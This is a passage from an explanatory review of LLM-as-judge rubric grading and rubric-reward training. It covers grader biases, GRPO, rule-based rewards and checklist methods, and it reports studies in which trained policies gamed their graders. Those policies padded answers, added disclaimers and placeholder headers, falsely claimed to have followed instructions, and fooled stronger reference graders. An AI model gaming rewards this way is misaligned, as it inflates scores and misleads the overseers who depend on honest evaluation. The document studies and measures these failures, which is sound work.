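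If a developer always lists the scores in the same order, every answer faces the same bias. A grader biased towards the last option will tend to score too high when 5 is last and too low when 1 is last, but it won't necessarily favour one writer over another. Even so, when Xu and colleagues compared four answers to each prompt using scores from the usual order and scores averaged over all ten orders, the top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

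Position bias can't explain all of these changes. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference for any position, yet its top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. The order seems to have shifted its verdicts on individual answers in ways that cancelled out overall. Averaging ten scores also separates answers that would tie on a five-point scale, which may account for some of the changes. A developer who uses such scores to pick the best of several answers will often get a different winner if the order changes.

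For five of the six graders, position bias was smallest with three or five levels and larger with two or nine, so reducing the number of levels does not reliably reduce the bias. The two-level scale is the closest of these to "met" or "not met", but each of its levels still described quality in general terms. A yes-or-no question about one fact may be less affected by the order of the options.

The order of the criteria also affected scores. When a grader scored several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the grader and dataset, and reached 0.8 in one case. A developer can avoid this by asking about one criterion at a time. For the order of the levels, averaging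 scores over three orders improved agreement with people 70% as much as averaging over ten.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examined whether graders follow the written meaning of a scale or a fixed idea of what high and low numbers mean. On SummEval, six of seven graders had the most trouble with coherence or relevance. They had the least trouble with consistency, meaning whether the summary's facts match the article, so they again did best on the criterion they could check against a source. GPT-5.4 was the exception and did worst on consistency.

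### Predicting a verdict without reading the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much a verdict depends on the criterion's wording. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, grade HealthBench answers from four other models. They then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion's text, without the answer or the patient's question.

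The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so guessing scores 50% even when one verdict is much more common. This correction is important here because always predicting the more common verdict would have been right almost 90% of the time on some answer sets.

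Criteria differ in difficulty. Nearly every answer meets "Advises seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse", while few meet a criterion that asks for the exact starting dose of a second-line drug. Someone who knew roughly how good a model was could therefore predict many of a perfect grader's verdicts without seeing any answers, although Bagaria and colleagues argue that the correct verdict should not be recoverable from the criterion alone. We would expect highly predictable verdicts from an accurate grader as well as from a biased one.

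The researchers recognised this problem and ran two further experiments. In one, they took 500 conversations with one criterion each and had another small model, Mistral-7B, write an answer that met the criterion and an answer that violated it. The grader should have passed one and failed the other. On 493 usable pairs, it gave these verdicts:

| Verdicts on the two answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
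| Correct on both | 186 | 37.7% |
| "Met" for both | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Not met" for both | 112 | 22.7% |
| Wrong on both | 88 | 17.8% |

A grader that guessed at random on each answer would judge both correctly in 25% of pairs, so 37.7% is only a modest improvement. About 60% of the individual verdicts were correct.

The criterion's wording does not easily explain the 88 pairs in the last row. A grader that ignored the answers and reacted only to the criterion would give both answers the same verdict and get one of them right. If it got both wrong, either it responded to some difference between the answers, or the answers were not what the researchers intended. Mistral-7B may well have written some "good" answers that missed the criterion and some "bad" ones that met it. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but give no error rate for the answers. Criteria that describe faults could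 add to the confusion, because an answer that "satisfies" one is a bad answer.

The other experiment kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. An unchanged verdict can be correct, however, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions ibuprofen fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it. Both verdicts were "not met" for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's, and many of those verdicts may have been correct. Both were "met", which is a clearer contradiction, for 0.8% and 3.1%.

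The study gives good reason to distrust Qwen2.5-7B as a medical grader. It doesn't show that stronger graders base their decisions on a criterion's wording, since a weak grader and imperfect reversals could produce most of these results. Repeating the study with a current model and pairs checked by clinicians would be much more informative.

Before trusting a grader, a developer can test it on pairs in which only the relevant fact differs. Agreement with existing labels is a weaker test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that graders unable to detect the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

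### Do scores on different criteria move together?

A grader that judges each criterion separately should give an answer different scores where its merits differ. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which model graders compare chatbot answers. For most criteria, the correlations between scores were above 0.93. At a correlation of 0.93, one score accounts for about 86% of the variation in another, so scoring several criteria gives little more information than scoring one.

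*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same benchmark, collected 12,000 judgments from GPT-4o and looked for common factors behind the scores. The scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on a single factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 would be complete dependence. The scores for safety and conciseness hardly depended on it. A separate correctness score does little to counter a bias towards style if it rises and falls with the style score.

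Feuer and colleagues also measured schematic adherence, the share of the variation in a grader's overall verdict that its criterion scores can explain. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, more than 90% was unexplained. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the explained share ranged from 10% to 74% across graders, with GPT-4o-mini highest, and treats the rest as implicit bias. This interpretation goes too far, because inconsistent grading also leaves variation unexplained. Low adherence is still a reason for caution about rubric prompts like Soumik's, which ask for a separate overall verdict.

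Some of the correlation that Feuer and colleagues found must reflect real differences in quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports correlations between essay traits of 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the grader, which fell to between 0.15 and 0.49 after adjustment for the writers' ability. But correctness and style are unlikely to correlate as strongly as 0.93 in the answers themselves.

It is also unclear whether the halo effect is stronger in models than in people. An initial comparison in the same essay study suggested that it was at least as strong in models. But when models and trained raters scored the same essays on the same traits, the effect was weaker in the models. On one set of essays, the typical model's correlation was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The study leaves the question open because the numbers vary greatly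 with the essays and the method of adjustment.

### Holistic and trait-by-trait essay scores

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open-weight models with human raters on three sets of essays. The best agreement, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.60 on the set where raters gave one overall score, 0.41 on a set with three traits and 0.32 on a set with six. The essays, writers and human raters also differed between the sets, so this comparison doesn't establish that splitting the judgment makes models worse.

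The evidence on longer instructions is better because the essays stayed the same. Kucia and colleagues gave the models either only the trait names or full descriptions of every level. For the best model, Llama 3.1-70B, full descriptions raised agreement on the overall score from 0.53 to 0.60, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 on the six-trait set and from 0.41 to 0.39 on the three-trait set. The researchers suspect that the models struggle to apply many long descriptions at once. The drop is only a tendency, since two of the other models improved slightly on the six-trait set.

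The errors also varied by trait. With the short instructions, Llama 3.1-70B marked grammar 1.04 points too low on a five-point scale and cohesion 0.12 too low. A general impression that shifted every trait equally would not produce this difference, but a halo effect is still possible because a grader can be much harsher on grammar and still let its overall opinion of each essay raise or lower all the marks. Kucia and colleagues did not report how strongly the trait scores correlated.

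Scoring by trait did not reliably weaken the link with length either. On the set with overall scores, length had a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores and 0.47 with Llama's. The correlations were nearly equal on the three-trait set, at 0.37 for the human scores and 0.39 for Llama's, and on the six-trait set Llama's was higher, at 0.33 against 0.18. This is a reason to check for length bias when a model scores traits, even if its overall scores correlated less with length than the human ones did. The correlations don't measure that bias directly.

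*LLM Judges as Raters* tried to weaken the halo effect by asking six of the cheaper graders for each trait in a separate call. The typical correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six graders. Separate calls cost more and may also increase self-preference. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when graders saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list, perhaps because a narrow question makes it easier to excuse a failure. A developer who grades criteria separately therefore has good reason to use a grader from a different model family.

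## Training on rubric scores: the methods and their reported gains

The three main methods for training models on written criteria are rule-based rewards, Rubrics as Rewards, and checklist feedback. Each beat some form of training on a single overall score. There is less evidence on whether the models' answers also grew longer, more heavily formatted or more confident.

### From four scores to one update

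Most recent rubric training uses group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *OR Else* (2026) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. Once the grader has scored a group of answers to the same prompt, the algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, the distance of its reward r from the group's average in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

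Training makes the policy more likely to repeat an answer with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat one with a negative advantage. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the headache question. The table shows their scores from an accurate grader and from the careless grader who accepts the wrong dose.

| Answer | Accurate score | Advantage | Careless score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
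| Short answer | 0.72 | +0.51 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Short answer plus a warning sign | 0.92 | +1.36 | 0.92 | +0.68 |
| Long answer with the wrong dose | 0.44 | −0.68 | 1.00 | +0.99 |
| "Yes, a healthy adult can take both" | 0.32 | −1.19 | 0.32 | −1.60 |

The careless grader misjudged only the long answer, but the mistake changed all four advantages, and training now slightly discourages the accurate short answer.

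Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that every word of an answer receives the same advantage. If an answer earns five points for a warning about severe headaches, training also reinforces the headache diary in the next paragraph. To learn that the diary was worthless, the policy needs other groups in which answers with a diary score no better than answers without one.

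Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Suppose three answers score 0.72 and a fourth scores 0.80 because it also suggests drinking water. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, larger than any in the table, for meeting the rubric's least important criterion. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect for questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong.

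GRPO can favour longer answers even when the rubric is unbiased. Its usual formula averages the update over the words in each answer, so a longer bad answer gets a smaller penalty per word. *OR Else* credits the developers of Dr. GRPO, a variant, with finding an optimization bias that can favour longer answers. The rubric may therefore be only part of the reason answers grow during training.

When all the answers in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them, and a pass-or-fail reward often produces such ties. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if each answer has a 10% chance of success, a group of eight will all get the same score 43% of the time. In their experiment, which trained a model to rewrite search queries, a pass-or-fail reward produced differing scores in only 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% for a reward that combined an expert rubric with measures of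 the search results. Rubrics are appealing for training largely because they can rank answers even when all of them fail.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI researchers developed an early rubric reward to train a chatbot to refuse unsafe requests briefly and politely, and to answer safe requests that only sound dangerous. Human raters had not always rewarded the right behaviour. For example, some preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

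Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A model grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. A linear formula multiplies these probabilities, and a few others derived from them, by weights. It then adds the result to a helpfulness score from a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to give each answer one overall mark:

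$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here φ stands for the probabilities and w for the weights. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For an unsafe request, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with faults, and one answer that gives the forbidden content. The fitting procedure looks for weights that make the better answer's total exceed the worse one's by at least 1. For each pair, it tries to reduce this quantity to zero:

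$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to refine the grader's instructions. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm than GRPO. They then compared the policy with a baseline trained only on helpfulness ratings and another trained on both helpfulness ratings and human safety ratings.

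| Test | Helpfulness only | With human safety ratings | With rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without forbidden content (researchers' labels) | 93.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Safe requests not refused (researchers' labels) | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| Answers to unsafe prompts judged safe by Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Safe but alarming prompts not refused (GPT-4's verdict) | 100.0% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

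Members of the research team labelled the answers in the first two rows without knowing which model had written each one. The harmonic mean of those rows is 97.1% for rule-based rewards, 91.7% for human safety ratings and 95.8% for helpfulness alone. The difference between 97.1% and 95.8% is within the margin of error, but the rule-based policy did much better than the helpfulness baseline on the unsafe prompts in the third row. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, was not part of the training reward, so its results are good evidence that the policy learned more than how to get high scores from its grader.

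The first version of the human-ratings baseline had to be fixed because it refused every safe request in the evaluation. It did so because too few of the rated examples were unnecessary refusals with low marks. A rule against unnecessary refusals does not depend on having such examples.

Mu and colleagues also measured the style of refusals. Their rules treat an ideal refusal as brief and count additional content as a fault. A medium-sized model that had learned from ideal examples gave ideal refusals 56% of the time. Further training on the helpfulness reward alone reduced this to zero, while training on the helpfulness and rule-based rewards together raised it to 77%. The model trained on human safety ratings reached 94%. Because the same propositions supplied both the reward and the style measurement, the 77% shows that the policy learned the rules but doesn't show whether readers liked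 its refusals better.

The method gives less protection against bias in ordinary answers. The helpfulness score is still part of the sum, so any bias in it toward long or confident answers remains unless a proposition counts against them. None of the tests measured the length or confidence of ordinary answers.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Safety rules apply to many prompts, but questions in medicine and science need their own criteria. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini for about 20,000 scientific ones. The models worked from reference answers and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with training weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. An answer earns the pitfall points by avoiding the mistake.

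The researchers turned the rubric into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the grader gives a verdict c on each criterion, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In implicit aggregation, the grader returns only one score, from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to a 0–1 range. This lets the grader treat an unsafe dose as disqualifying, even if the answer meets many minor criteria. But the grader's general impression of the answer can also affect the score more.

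One of the published rubrics shows how this process can favour length. The question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the one-sentence reference answer names ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, and under the training weights that sentence would score only 0.36. Most of the lost points are fair, because the question also asks for reasons and examples. But one optional criterion gives credit for additional examples or an explanation of how the substance dissolves, so extra material earns points even after the answer has covered the essentials.

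The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini graded its answers. The simplest baseline used GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 1 to 10 as the reward. Implicit aggregation beat that baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Implicit aggregation also did better overall than explicit aggregation.

Another experiment trained the policy on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other prompts from it. All the rubric rewards in this table used implicit aggregation.

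| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the grader a reference answer added 7.8 points to the overall-score method, and turning reference answers into rubrics added another 4.2. In Lin's exam experiment, too, the official answer contributed more than the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method clearly beat the overall-score method with a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points.

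In another comparison, the score was 37.2% both with and without pitfall criteria. The researchers suspect that models are poor at anticipating the mistakes worth penalising. The benefit of a rubric also varied with the grader. A rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a weak grader, Qwen-7B, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with Qwen-14B.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench test. If it mistakes confidence for accuracy, the policy can learn to sound confident and get credit for it in the test, so a stronger grader might not confirm the whole gain. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so the test in the main medical experiment did not reuse the training rubrics. GPQA has an answer key, so its result depends less on the grader, but the gain there is much smaller. The researchers did not report how training changed answer length.

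### Checklist feedback

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used rubrics to choose between pairs of answers. Small models first wrote answers of varying quality to an instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100. The researchers built these checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

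The larger model then scores each answer 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and the method averages the scores. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains three commas, the method averages the program's result with the model's score. It then adds up the item scores, weighted by importance, and labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected". It keeps only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. Direct preference optimization then trains the policy to favour the chosen answers. The policy wrote these answers before training began, so it had less opportunity than under GRPO to learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

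Scoring criteria from 0 to 100 can give some of them more influence than their weights imply. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally to a reward even when the grader correctly separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose a good answer scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for clarity, while a bad one scores 20 and 50. With equal weights, accuracy contributes seven times as much as clarity to the difference in reward.

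Early checklists led the policy to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers suspected reward hacking, so they added one item to every checklist and gave it maximum importance. The item required a direct response in a suitable tone, without excessive or off-topic information. The reported results come from checklists that include this item.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval and FollowBench test instruction-following, and the FollowBench figure is the share of answers that meet every constraint. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare chatbot answers, and each has a version that adjusts statistically for style or length.

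| Training signal | IFEval, strict | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | Style-adjusted | AlpacaEval | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Overall score from Qwen2.5-72B | 68.9 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because the same model graded the answers with and without a checklist. The checklist did better on every measure, and its lead on Arena-Hard was slightly larger after the style adjustment. On AlpacaEval, adjusting for length halved its lead over the overall score and removed two-thirds of its gain over the starting model. Longer answers may therefore explain part of the improvement on AlpacaEval, but style doesn't seem to explain the improvement on Arena-Hard.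 These adjustments are observational, like the Chatbot Arena adjustment, and the researchers did not test for overconfidence.

The paper's title claims more than the table supports. Skywork, a reward model that gives one overall score, beat the checklist method on both chat benchmarks even after the adjustments. The checklist method did better at following explicit instructions, but its strict IFEval score rose by only 0.1 points, and its main benefit there was avoiding the losses that the other methods caused. On a looser version of the test, which forgives extra lines and some formatting, its score rose from 75.0 to 77.3.

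Showing sample answers to the checklist writer also helped. The average IFEval score was 77.3 before training, 78.6 after training with checklists written from sample answers, and 76.9 after training with checklists written from the instruction alone. Shen and colleagues found something similar when they used rubrics only for grading.

### Checking rubric gains against other measures

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with Gunjal and colleagues' science rubrics and raised its rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Gunjal and colleagues reported a much smaller gain, 7%, on multiple-choice science questions. The two studies used different graders and baselines, so the contrast is only suggestive.

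Scores on the two kinds of test can move in opposite directions. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, cites a medical model called ConRub-Med. Rubric training raised the model's score on HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations, from 9.46 to 33.17, but its accuracy on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, fell from 22.41% to 17.55%.

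NAVER's team avoided such a loss by training separate models for rubric tasks and for questions with answer keys, then using all of them to teach a single model. When it reasoned before answering, that model scored 51.48 on HealthBench Hard, up from 23.80. Its MedXpertQA score barely changed, at 58.64%, so the HealthBench gain probably came more from how the model responds than from new medical knowledge. This can be a real improvement, since a good response may ask a patient for missing information, and a multiple-choice test can't measure that.

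The HealthBench result is also more independent than Gunjal and colleagues', because a Gemma model graded the answers in NAVER's training, while GPT-5-mini applied the physicians' criteria in the test. But the score isn't adjusted for length, and the NAVER team acknowledges that longer answers tend to meet more criteria.

Checking the answers directly gives more reason for concern. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with explicit aggregation on a set of medical rubrics called RubricHub, then used GPT-5.4 to grade its answers.

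| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rubric points earned | 22.6% | 35.7% |
| Share of sentences both necessary and correct | 46.6% | 25.5% |
| Average length in characters | 2,432 | 9,195 |

Without the rubric, GPT-5.4 chose the trained policy's answers over the starting model's only 3.1% of the time. On science prompts, where answers became only about two-thirds longer, it chose the trained policy's 38.6% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues had also seen answers nearly triple in length during rubric training.

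This preference runs against the usual length bias, but the damage may be smaller than the 3.1% suggests. GPT-5.4 rated conciseness, among other qualities, so padding could lower an answer's score. Training also capped text at 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 9,000 characters. If the test used the same cap, it may have cut off many answers. Gunjal and colleagues also used different rubrics, so the result doesn't show that their policy became as wordy.

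The same study compares the rubric reward with a holistic one, which depended only on whether the grader preferred an answer to the starting model's. The model trained on the holistic reward wrote answers averaging 3,584 characters. GPT-5.4 preferred them to the starting model's 65.4% of the time, though they earned fewer rubric points (27.5%). The holistic grader's instructions mentioned necessity and factual correctness, so it did not judge on general impression alone. Still, the rubric reward produced much longer answers than the holistic one, the opposite of what one would expect if fixed criteria reliably prevented length bias.

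Effects on tone and formatting vary more. In *QUBRIC* (2026), one kind of rubric training made answers 56% longer and increased hedging language by 114%. If the 114% is based on a total count, hedging rose by about 37% per character, so the answers also became more cautious.

Another policy learned to praise its own work. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) examined 541 answers to IFEval prompts after training with a rubric-based reward called Rubric-ARM. Of these, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment and 56 claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with 10 and 1 before training. A heading or bold line opened 117 answers, some of which may also be among the 133. The policy still failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. Its accuracy rose by 12 points when scoring ignored the first line, last line and bold or italic markings, so the additions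 themselves had broken many of the instructions. A different rubric reward in the same study produced at most 23 answers ending with a summary or self-assessment and at most 2 claims of compliance.

Training on rubric scores does not always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a policy trained on expert-written criteria for instruction-following gave perfect answers to 30 of 81 test prompts, up from 21, while its average answer became 33% shorter. Length showed no clear trend during training, so the shortening may be partly due to chance. Each prompt had only about seven criteria, and the policy already met most of them at the start, so it had little to gain from adding sentences.

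## Training experiments that trace what the policy exploits

A policy's rubric score can rise because its answers improve, because the grader makes more mistakes in its favour, or because the answers gain points while getting worse in ways that no criterion covers. Researchers have separated these causes by regrading the answers with stronger graders, grading them without the rubric, and planting a known bias in the grader. In the most detailed of these studies, a strong grader prevented most grading errors, but the trained policy still wrote longer answers with more false claims.

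### A weak grader, a strong grader and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 scientific ones, each with its own model-written rubric from RubricHub. They trained the policy twice in each subject, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else.

A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers with the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts were not used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of verdicts in both subjects. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were giving credit wrongly. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it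 in 4.4%.

The panel can also be wrong. Measured against human experts on a separate set of answers, its members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. The strong grader scored about 80, and the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts in the main data, which seems much higher than their agreement with experts and suggests that they share some of their mistakes.

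### The share of new credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{points of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{points of all newly credited criteria}}$$

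Suppose the policy's earlier answer to the headache question earned credit only for saying that an adult can take both drugs. At the next check, the grader also credits the daily maximum (6 points), the warning sign (5), the cold remedies (4) and the advice about water (2). All three panel members reject the daily maximum because the figure is wrong. Two of the three reject the warning sign because it is vague. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 6 of the 17 newly credited points, or 35%.

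With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better with the weak grader in medicine. Their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

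The rate could rise even if the policy wasn't learning to exploit the grader's weaknesses. The policy earns credit for easy criteria early, so the ones left to credit later are harder, and a grader probably makes more mistakes on those. Scores on the whole rubric are better evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising.

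HealthBench gave a similar result with physicians' criteria and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316. The paper reports that the weak-grader policy lost 25% of its gain, but the scores in its table give 19%. Either way, most of the early improvement was real and lasted, and later training did slight harm.

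In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a much steeper fall in science. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade its answers to prompts from other benchmarks. Sonnet's score for the science answers peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. In medicine, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% late in training, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. GPT-4o-mini was rarely too strict, withholding credit that Sonnet would have given on at most 3.1% of criteria.

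The policy in that experiment exploited formatting as well as length. Its late answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. In science, every late answer hit the length limit, so truncation may explain some of the fall in Sonnet's score.

A policy can learn to mislead the training grader and the panel together, so a flat exploitation rate does not prove safety. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors in training, describes an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning graders wrote answers that also fooled the stronger reference grader, so comparing graders would not have exposed the failure. The policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

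### Three types of verdict error

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. They sorted these cases by the requirement the grader failed to enforce.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For instance, a criterion might require both the largest single dose of paracetamol and the daily maximum, and the grader would accept an answer that gave only the daily maximum.

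In another 34.6%, the grader counted an implied point as stated. For example, an answer that says "check the labels of your other medicines" might get credit for warning that cold remedies can contain paracetamol.

In the remaining 29.4%, the answer earned credit for discussing the right topic or a related idea without making the claim that the criterion required. For example, a paragraph about following the recommended dose might earn the points for stating the 4 g limit, even though it never mentions the limit.

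The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions barely changed during training. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics, not weaknesses specific to one model. This is plausible, though one model wrote the description of each error and another sorted the descriptions, so some of the similarity may come from the sorting.

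An answer that touches briefly on many topics is most likely to receive all three kinds of undeserved credit. A grader's verdict errors can therefore favour long answers even if the grader has no bias toward length itself.

### A warning sign that needs no second grader

Regrading every answer with three large models is expensive. As a cheaper check, the researchers measured what they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. Then they calculated how likely the policy was to write those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

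$$\text{gap} = \text{average log-probability without the rubric} - \text{average log-probability with it}$$

The average is per token, so long answers don't dominate it. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without seeing the rubric what it would have written after seeing it. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. A developer could stop training when the gap is closest to zero, without paying for a panel.

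The gap can't reveal omissions, because the answers it is measured against are written to satisfy the rubric. With the strong medical grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though that run produced the omission result described below.

The measurement also showed that a rubric score depends heavily on knowing what the rubric's author wanted. The panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when the medical rubric was in its prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak grader never raised the score above 0.38. The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because many criteria state the fact they require, so the rubric gave the policy some of the answers.

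### Accurate verdicts and worse answers

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 prompts from the medical policy trained with the strong grader and from the untrained policy. The panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it.

When they graded without the rubric, the panel members also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

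| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Ratings from all three models showed the same pattern. A stronger training grader helped but did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

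The researchers think the cause lies in what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The gains varied widely within these groups:

| What the criterion checks | Weight | Met before | Met after |
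|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A topic appears | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A set of items appears | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific claim appears | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| The content is correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The policy gained most on disclaimers, which it can add to almost any medical answer without knowing much about the case. It improved much less on specific claims, which carried about half of the weight. It also improved little on style criteria, so formatting does not appear to have been the main source of the gains in this run.

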